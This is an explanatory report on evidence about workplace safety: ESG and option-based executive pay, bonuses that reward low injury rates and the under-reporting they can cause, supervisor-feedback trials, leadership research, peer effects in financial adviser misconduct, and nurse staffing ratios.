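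For goals that companies can measure precisely, only explicit incentives were associated with better results. Companies with an explicit safety target recorded about 0.5 fewer injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, where the average was 2.1. Companies with implicit safety targets showed no detectable difference. Greenhouse gas emissions relative to sales were about 41 per cent lower under explicit targets and no lower under implicit ones. For goals that are hard to measure, such as developing staff or supporting local communities, companies with implicit targets received better scores from rating agencies, and companies with explicit targets did not.

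One explanation is that discretion allows a board to be lenient. Among companies that disclosed their results for 2021, 85 per cent of those with implicit schemes met or exceeded all their targets, compared with 62 per cent of those with explicit schemes. But when a goal has no good measure, a formula can reward the wrong thing, and a board's judgement may work better.

Michaely and colleagues say they cannot establish cause and effect. They compared each company with itself over time, which rules out fixed differences between companies as an explanation, but a company may adopt a safety target just as it starts to take safety more seriously. They found no sign that companies' overall environmental and social scores were already rising before such pay began, but they had too few cases to run the same check on injuries. The injury result is also based on only 2,462 yearly observations, mostly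 from larger sites and hazardous industries. The injury figures come from employers' own records, which is a serious weakness when their executives earn more if the figures are low.

Gantchev, Giannetti and Hober (2026), in *Beyond ESG*, doubt that most such targets are meant to change conduct. They studied chief executives' contracts at 10,636 companies in 34 countries from 2011 to 2021, and judged environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance from news coverage instead of the companies' own reports. When a company's overall ESG coverage improved by one standard deviation, its chief executive's total pay was about 5.6 per cent higher, whether or not the contract contained ESG targets. Good news on the specific targets in the contract added only about 1.6 per cent to total pay, and nothing detectable to bonuses and share awards, the part of pay meant to motivate.

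The choice of targets also fits poorly with Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, which implies that boards should reward whatever executives are neglecting. Gantchev and colleagues found that companies tended to add targets on subjects where they had recently done well. One standard deviation of better news on a subject raised the chance of a new target on it by 0.39 percentage points, from a base of 0.6 per cent. Very bad news on a subject made a new target slightly less likely. Companies also added targets of all kinds after many shareholders voted against their executives' pay, and shareholder support later rose. This looks like decoupling in the pay contract itself, with targets added to satisfy shareholders.

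These findings do not rule out a real effect from a minority of schemes. Gantchev and colleagues did not separate explicit from implicit targets, and Michaely and colleagues classed only 37 per cent of safety targets as explicit. Even explicit schemes may involve little money. In the 277 companies for which Michaely and colleagues could calculate the share, environmental and social targets accounted for an average of 4.3 per cent of the chief executive's pay in 2021. An executive who can earn far more from the share price has good reason to focus on that first.

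### Share options for executives and for ordinary staff

A share option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a price set now. Suppose that price and the current share price are both $50, and a chief executive can take a gamble that is equally likely to raise the share price to $80 or lower it to $20. Shareholders gain nothing on average. An option holder gains $30 if the gamble succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, an average gain of $15. Options can therefore make risky decisions attractive, including cuts to safety. In most years the savings from such cuts add to profit, and any disaster hurts workers and shareholders more than it hurts the option holder.

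Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz (2024), in *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct*, tested this on 1,916 US companies from 2000 to 2018. They calculated how much each chief executive's wealth would rise if the company's share price became more volatile, and compared this with official penalties for breaches of safety and labour law. When this incentive to take risks was one standard deviation stronger, companies had 6.7 per cent more violations and 5.5 per cent higher penalties. The average company had 0.4 violations a year, so the effect is modest, at roughly one extra violation every 37 years.

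Chircop and colleagues also used a natural experiment. In 2005 a new US accounting rule made companies count share options as an expense, and many then granted executives fewer of them. The researchers estimated that violations and penalties fell as a result. They traced the link between options and violations to heavier workloads and lower spending on items that include safety. The link was weaker where board members were less busy, presumably because they could supervise management more closely. Companies with many violations were also more profitable, which may be why boards tolerate the risk.

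Customers may be at risk too. NC State ERM Initiative's *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, a summary of a 2014 study in the *Strategic Management Journal*, describes the same pattern among food, drink and medical device companies. Those that paid their chief executives more in options were more likely to recall a product later. The link was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives. Perhaps their reputations depend more on the company, though the correlation alone cannot show that.

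Options for ordinary staff seem to have the opposite effect. Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety*, found that these options lowered injury rates. Their explanation is that options encourage employees to stay and cooperate, so crews are more experienced and people look out for one another. Consistent with this, the effect was stronger where workers could easily change employers and where individuals could more easily leave the effort to others. An earlier version of the study also found a weaker effect where unions were strong. Their tests ruled out the possibility that employees with options had simply stopped reporting safety problems to protect the share price.

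The multitask model may help to explain the difference. An ordinary worker's options do not reward any one task, so they give the worker no particular reason to favour production over safety. A single worker can also do little to make the share price more volatile, whereas a chief executive can cut the whole company's safety budget. This matters for AI companies, where many ordinary employees hold equity.

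Both studies of options rely on the same accounting rule, which affected executives and ordinary staff at once. Chircop and colleagues think it unlikely that the rule changed violations except through chief executives' incentives, but the findings of Chen and colleagues suggest that it could also have done so through ordinary staff's options. If companies cut those options too, that would have raised injuries and perhaps violations. The two effects would work against each other, so each study may understate the effect it measured. This does not undermine either finding, but it makes the size of both effects uncertain.

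### When a falling injury rate proves little

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness. An independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, opens with this case. The case shows why safety specialists distrust rewards for low injury rates, though it does not prove that the bonuses contributed to the explosion.

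GAO distinguishes two kinds of safety incentive programme. Rate-based programmes reward workers for having few recorded injuries, for example with a $100 bonus for a year without one. Behaviour-based programmes reward particular acts, such as pointing out a hazard. GAO estimated from a survey that 22 per cent of US manufacturers had rate-based programmes in 2010 and 14 per cent had behaviour-based ones. Customers may add to the pressure for low injury rates. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38 per cent of those asked for their injury rates by potential clients had a rate-based programme, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

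A rate-based bonus pays a crew as much for reporting fewer injuries as for having fewer. Suppose a plant has 20 injuries a year and workers report 12 of them, or 60 per cent, the low end of what the nurses surveyed by Halbesleben and colleagues reported. If a bonus persuades them to report only 9, the recorded rate falls by a quarter although the plant is as dangerous as before. Michaely and colleagues found a drop of about that size under explicit safety targets, and their data cannot show how much of it came from safer work.

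Workers who hide injuries may go without proper treatment, and the hazard stays in place for the next person because nobody has recorded it. A scheme that reduces reporting can therefore make work more dangerous while the number of recorded injuries falls.

It is hard to show that bonuses have this effect. Experts and industry officials told GAO that rate-based rewards may discourage reporting, especially when the injury is minor, the reward is large or a whole team loses its prize over one report. But GAO found only two studies, published between 2001 and 2011, that tested whether incentive programmes changed reporting, and neither found a link. Both relied on workers' impressions of how often injuries were reported. One surveyed nurses about rate-based rewards, and the other examined behaviour-based rewards, which give workers less reason to hide injuries. Researchers rarely have access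 to workers' medical records, so they usually cannot identify people who were hurt but did not report it.

*Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of 1,020 apprentice carpenters in the American Midwest about their current building sites. Only 46 per cent said workers reported injuries all or most of the time, and over 30 per cent said they rarely or never did. The table compares sites with and without each practice. A ratio below 1 means regular reporting was less common on sites with the practice.

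| Practice on the site | Apprentices on such sites | Share saying injuries are usually reported | Ratio to other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline for being injured | 70 | 24% | 0.51 |
| Rewards to supervisors for few injuries | 58 | 47% | 1.00 |
| Discipline for failing to report | 165 | 48% | 1.04 |
| Drug testing after an injury | 470 | 50% | 1.14 |
| Safety coaching | 221 | 53% | 1.22 |
| Rewards to individuals for no injury | 138 | 56% | 1.23 |
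| Rewards to groups for few injuries | 84 | 57% | 1.26 |

Punishing injured workers had by far the clearest link to reporting. Regular reporting was half as common where employers disciplined injured workers, and only 30 per cent of apprentices on those sites felt they could report an injury without worrying about their job, compared with 66 per cent elsewhere. Threatening to punish people who failed to report made no detectable difference.

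Reporting was more common where workers received rewards for avoiding injury, contrary to what critics of these schemes expect. The most likely explanation is that better-run sites use several safety practices together, since sites with reward programmes also tended to have coaching. The survey cannot establish the cause, because it recorded impressions at one point in time and did not adjust for combinations of practices. Lipscomb and colleagues warn against concluding that rewards have no effect on reporting. One carpenter described a crew being told: "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days." Of the 150 apprentices who knew of colleagues using private health insurance for a work injury, 37 per cent gave fear of discipline or of losing a prize as a reason.

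A manager can partly check whether a falling injury rate is real by looking at severity, because workers can hide a cut hand but not an amputation. GAO cites one study, at a large retail chain, which suggested that drug tests after accidents discouraged workers from reporting relatively minor injuries. If reported minor injuries fall and serious ones do not, under-reporting is a plausible explanation. But most individual workplaces have too few serious injuries for this comparison to be reliable within a year or two.

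Lipscomb and colleagues describe the opposite pattern at a large university building project in Colorado. The project rewarded workers and supervisors for having few injuries, but it also penalised anyone who failed to report one and removed hazards where possible. It recorded quite high rates of minor injuries and very few serious ones, as would be expected on a safe site where people report honestly. Because this was a single project without a comparison group, it shows only that rewards for low injury rates need not suppress reporting.

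### Paying for safe acts and for reports

The usual proposal is to stop rewarding low injury counts and instead reward what people do to prevent injuries, including reporting hazards, near misses and mistakes. Workers cannot earn such a reward by keeping quiet. One apprentice in the carpenters' survey described a contractor that gave monthly prizes for reporting and correcting hazards. The US workplace-safety regulator has moved some way in this direction. One of its schemes exempts well-run employers from routine inspections, but excludes any with programmes that reward low injury rates.

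The evidence for the proposal is encouraging but thin. GAO found six studies of incentive programmes, and only one, from 2002, compared the two kinds directly. In that study, rewarding behaviour reduced the injury rate, while rewarding low injury rates did not. Two more studies found fewer injuries, but they combined both kinds of programme, so they cannot show which kind worked. In one of these, the reduction was short-lived and came only a few years after the programmes began. A study of safe practices was inconclusive, and the one study of reporting found no effect. GAO judged that all six had weaknesses that prevented general conclusions.

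Feedback on observed behaviour also has some support. In the carpenters' survey, regular reporting was 22 per cent more common on sites with safety coaching. But Lipscomb and colleagues are sceptical of programmes that focus on workers' behaviour. They argue that changes in behaviour fade once the rewards stop, whereas redesigning a dangerous process or replacing a harmful material protects everyone for as long as the change lasts. At the chemical plant, a permanent ventilation system in the tank would probably protect workers better than a prize for testing the air.

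Rewards for safe acts also create a milder form of the multitask problem. If a company pays for each hazard report, staff may send in ten reports about loose cables and none about the foreman's habit of skipping the air test. Paying people to wear helmets may increase helmet use and change little else. The acts that matter most, such as objecting to a colleague's plan, are often the hardest to count. Michaely and colleagues' findings on hard-to-measure goals suggest leaving rewards for such acts to a manager's judgement, though their study did not test this for speaking up.

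Rewards at different levels can also conflict. A company might give workers prizes for reporting injuries while paying its plant managers for a low injury rate, so every report costs a manager money. Lipscomb and colleagues point out that a safety officer may want every injury reported while a foreman wants to fire the person who was hurt. They also note that the effect of senior managers' calls for safety may depend on how injuries affect the foreman.

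GAO concluded that how employers manage safety influences reporting more than any single programme does. Sixteen of the 21 studies it found on the subject linked a good safety culture to safer behaviour, fewer injuries or better reporting. Three of the four that looked specifically at reporting found workers more likely to report where the culture was good. Many of these studies relied on surveys and workers' memories, so they share the weaknesses of other research on safety climate. Even so, a prize for reporting a hazard is unlikely to persuade a worker who expects the supervisor to resent the report.

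## The view that leaders' daily conduct decides

A worker who expects the supervisor to resent a hazard report has usually learned this by watching how the supervisor treats people who cause delays. Those who put leadership first think that most of what a company does about safety reaches its crews through supervisors' conduct. A training course or a bonus scheme may favour caution, but the supervisor decides during the shift whether the crew can take an extra hour, and the crew judges from that decision how much safety matters. Dov Zohar, an Israeli researcher whose 1980 paper began the study of safety climate, developed the theory behind this view and ran several of the trials that test it.

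### How a crew works out what counts

Workers often fail to protect themselves, even though they are the ones who get hurt. Zohar and Luria (2003) noted in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* that about 40 per cent of work accidents happened because people did not use the protective gear provided, and that this share had not changed in more than 20 years. Their explanation is that caution always means slower work, extra effort or discomfort, while its benefit is an accident that does not happen. People also underestimate rare dangers to themselves. A crew that skips the air test finishes early and almost always comes to no harm, so each night the test seems unnecessary. Only something equally immediate is likely to outweigh the drawbacks of caution, and the supervisor's reaction can do that.

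Workers watch what their supervisor puts first when instructions conflict, because on a quiet day they can follow most of their instructions. They see which ones the supervisor will give up only when a job is late. According to Zohar (2014), they also want to know whether they would be better off cutting corners to work faster.

The crew learns little from a single decision, because the supervisor may have had a good reason to waive the air test that night. They therefore look for a pattern. They infer that safety comes first if the supervisor holds up nine late jobs out of ten for the test, and that it doesn't if the supervisor waives the test on every late job.

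Members of a crew watch the same supervisor and talk to each other, so they tend to form a shared view of the priority the supervisor gives to safety. This shared view is the crew's safety climate. Its level is how high they think that priority is, and its strength is how much they agree. A supervisor who waives a safety test on half the late jobs leaves the crew unsure of that priority. Zohar and Luria (2004) studied army field units in *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices* and found that the priority leaders habitually gave to safety over the mission predicted the level of climate, while leaders' consistency predicted its strength. Climate partly explained the link between leaders' habits and injuries over the next six months.

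Finally, workers act on what they have inferred, because they can use it to predict what will earn approval. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, give a reason why the supervisor should matter more here than the company. The company's rewards, such as a pay rise or a good annual review, are slow and uncertain. A supervisor praises, criticises or decides who gets the better shifts almost daily, and people give too much weight to frequent, immediate consequences. The argument resembles the case for incentives, except that the reward is informal and comes from one person.

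Supervisors also have considerable freedom. Written procedures cannot cover every situation, and companies usually ask for both speed and safety without saying which comes first. Two crews in the same plant can therefore have quite different climates under the same manual. Zohar and Luria tested this across companies and found that a company's overall climate was related to workers' safety behaviour only through the climate of each crew. If this is right, a chief executive's concern for safety makes crews safer only to the extent that it changes how supervisors behave. Supervisors had somewhat less room to differ where work was routine and governed by detailed rules, but this effect was smaller.

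### What surveys show about leaders

*A Meta-Analysis of Leadership and Workplace Safety* (Lyubykh, Turner and colleagues, 2022) combined 175 articles covering 104,364 employees in North America, Europe and Asia. It compared three constructive kinds of leadership with two harmful ones. Task-oriented leaders set clear expectations for the work, relational leaders attend to people's needs, and change-oriented leaders try to inspire. Passive leaders avoid acting until something goes wrong, and destructive leaders are often abusive.

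All three constructive kinds of leadership were associated with better safety results and fewer injuries. Task-oriented leadership was most closely linked to climate, motivation, compliance and participation, and relational leadership to workers' attitudes. Inspiring leadership, which management books tend to praise most, had a sizeable link only to climate and participation. Haskayne School of Business' *When safety is at stake, clarity and context seem to matter more* (2022), an account from the researchers' own university, suggests that people working near hazards need clear instructions and may find messages about change ambiguous.

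Passive leadership was associated with a poorer safety climate, less compliance and more injuries, and destructive leadership was worse still. A supervisor who never mentions the air test until someone collapses is therefore a risk, just as one who tells the crew to skip it is. A company that trains its supervisors in inspiring leadership but leaves a passive one in charge of the tank crew has probably spent its money badly.

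Task-oriented leadership worked better where workers saw the risks as high, and workers there also tolerated more intimidation. Older workers responded less well than younger ones to leaders who tried to inspire them. Lyubykh and colleagues conclude that no single style works everywhere, and that combining styles may work better than relying on one.

Leaders are also not the only people who shape a crew's view of safety. He, Wang and Payne (2019), in *How is safety climate formed*, compared 38 possible influences on safety climate across 136 studies. Interactions between people at work had the strongest links to it, ahead of leadership. This may partly be because the categories overlap, since a conversation with a supervisor is also an interaction, but it is a reason to doubt that the supervisor alone determines the crew's view.

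Most of these figures are survey correlations, and in many of the surveys the same workers rated both the leader and the climate. The two ratings also overlap in content, because the questionnaires measure a crew's climate through questions about the supervisor. One scale, for example, includes an item on whether the supervisor insists on protective equipment even when it is uncomfortable. On such a scale, good supervision and good climate correlate partly because the two ratings measure some of the same behaviour.

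A crew's behaviour could also affect its supervisor's, just as injuries can affect safety climate, because a careful crew gives its supervisor fewer reasons to cut corners or lose patience. To settle this, researchers have to change what supervisors do and see whether anything else changes.

### Changing what supervisors talk about

In *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018) list only eight intervention studies, most of them aimed at supervisors. Zohar ran three of the eight, so much of the evidence comes from one research group.

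The earliest of the three, *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002), describes a study at a metal-processing plant. Researchers repeatedly asked workers about their latest conversation with their supervisor, and each week told the supervisors of 18 crews how often those conversations had dealt with safety. The supervisors' own bosses saw the same figures and used them to make clear that safety came first. Supervisors of 18 other crews received no feedback.

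Safety came up in 9 per cent of the conversations at the start and 58 per cent later. In the crews whose supervisors received feedback, minor injuries fell and earplug use and safety climate improved. The other 18 crews did not change. This trial came closest to measuring harm. Workers might have become less willing to report minor injuries to supervisors who now talked about safety more often, but the improvement in earplug use does not depend on injury reports.

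Zohar and Luria then tried a similar method in three Israeli companies for their 2003 study. For three months, supervisors received feedback every two weeks. Their section managers told them how they compared with their colleagues, expressed approval or disapproval, and set a goal for the next two weeks. Senior managers received summaries that included output figures, to show them that the extra attention to safety was not slowing production. Observers counted unsafe acts in each plant before and during the feedback, and for four months afterwards. The last two columns of the table give the levels the plants had reached by the end of the study.

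| Workplace | Conversations dealing with safety, before | Conversations dealing with safety, after | Unsafe acts, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil refinery, refining section | 35% | 70% | near zero |
| Oil refinery, canning and distribution | 25% | 65% | near zero |
| Factory making pasta and baked goods | 54% | 68% | near zero |
| Dairy plant | 15% | nearly 50% | nearly 30% |

Unsafe acts initially made up about 20 per cent of observations in the refining section, 30 per cent in canning and distribution, and 16 per cent at the pasta factory. Supervisors in the refinery and the dairy plant kept talking about safety more often even after the feedback stopped, which suggests that managers had changed what they expected of the job.

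The details of the dairy plant fit the theory well. The habit that changed least was wedging doors open, which forklift drivers did because closing each door meant stopping twice. This safety rule took the most time to follow, so under the theory it should have needed the most attention from supervisors. The plant's manager had also asked for feedback on product quality. Supervisors talked about quality more often than safety throughout, and workers broke the quality rules less often than the safety rules.

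Zohar and Luria had no comparison group, so their results could have other explanations. Observers walked through each plant twice a week, and people often behave better when watched, although the researchers thought workers ignored the observers after the first fortnight. A multinational known for its safety standards had also just bought a majority stake in the pasta factory. The researchers report strong correlations, from −.57 to −.91, between how often supervisors discussed safety and how often workers broke rules. But any two things that change steadily over the same months will correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other.

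It is also unclear how much of the change came from the supervisors' conduct and how much from pressure on them. Their bosses ranked them and asked them to explain their scores. At the dairy plant, where results were weakest, managers put less punitive pressure on supervisors than at the other companies. A defender of incentives could reasonably say that the programme changed supervisors' incentives and that this led to better conversations.

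### A randomised trial

Zohar and Polachek's trial in a heavy manufacturing company addresses several of these problems. They randomly assigned 13 supervisors to receive feedback and 13 to receive none until the end. Student interviewers phoned seven to nine workers in each team at random times and asked how much the supervisor seemed to care about safety, speed and teamwork in their last conversation.

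Zohar and Polachek gave each supervisor in the feedback group two private sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart. A graduate student with about an hour's training showed the supervisor a bar chart of the workers' answers, beside the average for other supervisors, and asked the supervisor to say what scores he wanted to reach by the next session. The student gave no advice on how to reach them. The researchers did not share individual results with management, so supervisors had less reason to fear a poor score than in the earlier studies.

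By the second round of calls, supervisors' perceived emphasis on safety had risen from 1.84 to 2.78 on a three-point scale, and their perceived emphasis on speed had fallen from 2.27 to 1.41. Neither changed much in the comparison group. The researchers surveyed workers six to eight weeks before and after the programme. At both times, two outside safety consultants, who did not know which teams were in which group, inspected every team's work area.

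| Measure | Teams with feedback, before and after | Other teams, before and after | Extra change with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32, 3.93 | 3.19, 3.29 | +0.51 |
| Workers' own safety behaviour (1–5) | 2.81, 3.20 | 2.75, 2.93 | +0.21 |
| Teamwork (1–5) | 2.92, 3.44 | 2.67, 2.71 | +0.48 |
| Workload (1–5) | 2.75, 2.37 | 2.73, 2.64 | −0.29 |
| Consultants' safety audit (1–10) | 6.01, 7.79 | 6.23, 6.09 | +1.92 |

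Dividing the extra change by the spread of scores at the start gives a rough effect size (d) of 0.7 for climate, 0.3 for safety behaviour and about 1.6 for the audit. The audit effect is very large, but with only 13 teams in each group, the true figure could be much smaller.

The audit is the most valuable result because it did not rely on workers' own ratings. Their ratings of safety climate could have improved simply because their supervisor now mentioned safety more often. The consultants scored only hazards that a team could control, such as fire risks, handling of materials and protective equipment, and a worker's opinion of the boss could not directly affect those scores. The groups worked on the same site, and any influence the feedback group had on its neighbours would have made the difference between the groups look smaller than it was.

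The trial still has weaknesses. One supervisor refused to take part because he was about to retire, so the researchers moved his team to the comparison group and replaced it with another, which slightly weakens the randomisation. The teamwork messages at the start averaged 0.77 and 0.84 on a scale that supposedly started at 1, so either the scale or the figures contain a mistake. Zohar and Polachek did not measure injuries. They planned to return after a year but cancelled because the company changed owners, so their only evidence that the effect lasted came from casual conversations with some participants.

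They did not report output either. Supervisors pressed workers less for speed, and workers felt less burdened. If the teams also produced less, the company gave up output for better audit scores, and its managers might not have accepted that for long.

### Training leaders in a classroom and on site

A longer programme in the Swedish construction industry had a weaker test. Grill, Ulfdotter Samuelsson and colleagues (2023), in *Individualized behavior-based safety-leadership training*, randomly assigned 68 construction site managers to training or no training. The training took about 24 hours, in five sessions over nine weeks, and taught managers to listen to workers and give specific praise for safe conduct. Each manager picked a behaviour to encourage on their site.

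One manager wanted each subcontractor to clear a floor before the next one started there. The manager asked the subcontractors how long they needed on each floor, built the timetable from their answers, and met each of them on the day the floor was due, to praise good work. This changed the subcontractors' working conditions as well as how the manager talked with them. Workers who help set a schedule are less likely to need to cut corners to meet it.

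Six weeks after the last session, the trained managers rated themselves higher on every measure, with d between 0.64 and 0.99. The untrained managers showed no significant change. Each d is a group's average change divided by how much the changes varied between managers, so these values are not comparable with the d of 0.3 or 0.7 calculated for the manufacturing trial.

Grill and colleagues had too few managers to test the difference between the trained and untrained groups, so they tested each group separately. Trained managers' ratings of their own safety feedback rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, but untrained managers' ratings rose by 0.20, so the training can account for only about 0.32 points of the increase.

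The final analysis also included only 35 of the 68 managers. To count as trained, a manager had to attend all five sessions and answer the questionnaires, and only 16 did, fewer than half of those assigned to the training. The managers who stayed were probably the keenest, so the comparison is no longer between two random groups. Managers who have just spent 24 hours learning to give praise may also overestimate how much of it they give. Trainers visited the sites and watched managers use what they had learned, but nobody asked the workers, and the researchers did not count injuries. The trial therefore shows that motivated managers believed they had changed, but it cannot show that their sites became safer.

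### Senior leaders

Supervisors' bosses took part in the early trials, but there is much less experimental evidence about senior leaders. Theory predicts that senior leaders matter mainly through the people below them. RAND Europe, a research institute, reviewed 80 studies published between 2015 and 2025 for Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026). It found that companies tended to have fewer injuries and better safety climates where senior managers set clear goals, paid for staff and equipment, visited sites, monitored results and encouraged reporting.

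The reviewers graded the 80 studies by design. Six were reviews of earlier research, 36 were large comparisons across several sites, 27 were small single-site studies, 10 were descriptive, and only one was a randomised trial. The reviewers regard over half of the studies as robust, but they did not assess how well researchers carried out each one, and they say that most of the evidence is correlational.

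Some of the correlations concern the chief executive's background and personality. In the review's account, Zhang and colleagues found 12.7 per cent lower rates of injury and illness at US companies whose chief executives had worked in several industries. Qian and colleagues found 16 to 18 per cent fewer injuries under chief executives who concentrated on avoiding errors, and about 9 per cent more under those who concentrated on growth. O'Sullivan and colleagues found fewer safety failures under chief executives who appeared greedier, perhaps because they feared for their reputations. These findings are more useful to a board choosing a chief executive than to a chief executive deciding how to act day to day. Companies that already take safety seriously may also appoint cautious people, which could explain some of the correlations.

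The only randomised trial in the review tested a programme for owners and senior managers of small businesses in Colorado. Schwatka, Dally and colleagues (2022), in *Small + Safe + Well*, offered them six hours of training, up to three coaching sessions and an online tool for tracking goals. A year later, employees saw no improvement in their leaders' conduct, in safety climate or in their own behaviour. Formal policies improved in businesses both with and without the training. The Lloyd's Register Foundation review credits the training with the better policies, but the trial does not support that conclusion.

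The trial's null result is disappointing, since an earlier survey from the same project, *Total Worker Health Leadership and Business Strategies Are Related to Safety* (Schwatka, Dally and colleagues, 2020), had found that leaders' commitment to safety was closely related to climate across 53 small firms. But the trial was too weak to refute that finding. Only 36 of the 97 businesses that enrolled remained in the analysis, along with 250 of the 2,785 employees who had answered the first survey.

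In CLEAR's *Small + Safe + Well*, the US Department of Labor's evidence reviewers rated the trial's causal evidence as low. They pointed out that nine businesses assigned to the training had not taken it in time, and that the researchers had counted them in the comparison group. The Lloyd's Register Foundation review places the trial in its top grade because of the trial's design, but it is weaker evidence about leadership than Zohar and Polachek's trial, which the review did not cover.

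The review also reports that commitments from the top, such as budgets, training and equipment, matter only when they fit the way the work is done and middle managers reinforce them. This claim is based on two studies, and the reviewers had excluded 20 others because those focused on supervisors or middle managers. Zohar and Luria's finding that company climate works through the climate of each crew is better support for the claim, though it is also a correlation.

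The review found that senior leaders who visit a site and then do nothing about workers' concerns may reduce trust. If a plant manager tours the tanks and hears that the ventilation is broken, the crew will watch whether it gets fixed. A supervisor who has to finish on time with broken ventilation has no safe way to do the job, even if they talk about safety in every conversation.

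## The view that staffing, authority and outside checks matter more than persuasion

A plant manager could also change how the job is staffed and checked without changing the supervisor or the crew's opinions. Suppose the manager adds a worker to the tank crew solely to test the air. The tester reports to the company's safety director instead of the supervisor, and keeps the key to the hatch. A government inspector may arrive unannounced and ask to see the readings. The crew may still think the test is a waste of time, but nobody climbs in until the tester unlocks the hatch.

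People who put staffing, authority and outside checks first can accept that values matter. They argue that changing people's minds is slow and that the change is easily lost when a new supervisor arrives or the company cancels next year's course. A legal minimum number of staff has an effect for as long as someone enforces it, whatever managers think of it.

### Who joins and who leaves

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that organisations fill up with similar people over time through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places that seem to suit them, employers choose applicants who fit in, and those who fit badly leave. If he is right, an organisation's culture is largely the sum of its staff's characters, and a values course comes too late to help a crew whose cautious members have already left.

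Early support for the theory was weak. In *People Make the Place?*, researchers gave people job offers from two organisations and asked them to accept one. Of the needs the researchers measured, only the need for achievement differed between those who chose one organisation and those who chose the other.

The evidence from American financial advisers, whose misconduct records are public, is much better. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) followed about 1.2 million of them from 2005 to 2015, and compared offenders with colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. About half of offenders lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of these found another job in the industry within a year, so roughly 72 of every 100 offenders either kept their jobs or soon found new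 ones.

Advisers with a record tended to move to firms that already had more such advisers, even when their old firm had dissolved and everyone there had to look for work. The firms that hired most of them were also less likely to dismiss anyone for new misconduct. At a few large firms more than one adviser in seven had a record, while at others fewer than one in a hundred did.

Misconduct also affects where honest advisers choose to work. *Misconduct and Market Implications of Honest Advisers' Decisions* (Gelman and Shoham, 2026) covers American advisers from 2004 to 2019. Among those with clean records, 17.8 per cent left their firm after misconduct there, compared with 15.3 per cent otherwise. Advisers who had a record themselves barely reacted. The honest advisers who left moved to firms with less misconduct, and in counties where more of them left, firms that tolerated misconduct later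 hired a larger share of dishonest advisers. This fits the finding by Kowaleski and colleagues that advisers who had passed the ethics-heavy exam were quicker to leave employers hit by scandal.

Gelman and Shoham think that these advisers leave mainly to protect their reputations. Advisers with clean records were more likely to leave when the misconduct happened nearby or appeared in the media, and when their firm had joined an agreement that lets departing advisers take clients with them. An employer that is slow to dismiss offenders may therefore lose honest staff, even if those staff are not especially principled. This lesson is harder to apply in other industries, because a company hiring welders, for example, has no public register of skipped air tests to consult.

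### Whom people work beside

Similar people end up together, so a cluster of offenders in one office does not prove that they influenced each other. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015) got round this problem in *Is Fraud Contagious?* by studying 483 mergers of financial advisory firms between 1999 and 2011.

Suppose a firm with branches in Boston and Chicago merges with a rival that has branches in the same cities. Some of the rival's Boston staff have committed fraud, but none of its Chicago staff have. The firm's own advisers all go through the same merger, but only those in Boston gain colleagues with a history of fraud. If the Boston advisers then commit more fraud than the Chicago ones, the new colleagues are the likely cause.

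Dimmock and colleagues found that advisers were 38 per cent more likely to commit fraud in the three years after a merger if their new colleagues had an above-average rate of past fraud. Fewer than two advisers in a hundred commit fraud in a three-year period, so the increase is well under one extra offender per hundred. To check whether chance could explain the result, the researchers randomly reassigned advisers to branches in 5,000 simulations. The real estimate was more than twice the largest simulated one.

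The effect was about the same size when they left supervisors out of the sample, and a new supervisor with a history of fraud made no significant difference. These results count somewhat against the view that leaders' conduct is decisive, although a supervisor with a clean record can still be lax. They fit the values view better, because working adults evidently pick up norms from other people, in this case from colleagues and without any programme.

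Tookes and Yimfor (2025), in *Misconduct Synergies*, found that new reports of misconduct fell overall by 17 to 22 per cent after mergers of investment advisory firms. This was partly because employees with bad records left the acquired firm, though many of them stayed in the industry. The result is compatible with the finding of Dimmock and colleagues, because they compared branches within the same merged firm. An employer that removes an offender probably prevents some future misconduct by that person and by colleagues, but may pass both risks on to the next employer.

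### How many people there are

A nurse with ten minutes to do twenty minutes' work will skip something, no matter how much they care about patients. Hospitals are a good place to measure the effect of staffing because they record deaths reliably and some governments set minimum numbers of nurses by law.

In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios by law for selected hospitals. McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality*, compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 that treated similar patients but were exempt. They used the records of over 230,000 patients from the year the law took effect and over 257,000 from two years later. The odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11 per cent in the hospitals under the law and rose by 7 per cent in the others, though that rise could be due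 to chance. Readmissions within a week rose by 6 per cent in the comparison hospitals and did not change in those under the law.

In hospitals that reduced the number of patients per nurse by one, patients had 7 per cent lower odds of death. McHugh and colleagues estimate that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost.

This is a natural experiment with a large sample and an outcome, deaths, that nobody can under-report. However, Queensland chose which hospitals had to comply, and the researchers had only one measurement from before the change, so they could not show that deaths had been following the same trend in both groups.

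English researchers compared each ward's staffing with its own average, so that differences between hospitals would not distort the results. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* covers 626,313 admissions. The hazard of death (the risk of dying at any given moment) was 8 per cent higher for each of a patient's first five days on which the ward had fewer registered nursing hours than usual. In *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, an earlier study of 138,133 patients, the increase was 3 per cent for each such day. Deaths in that study were more common both when a ward had few nursing assistants and when it had many, so extra staff with less training may not replace nurses.

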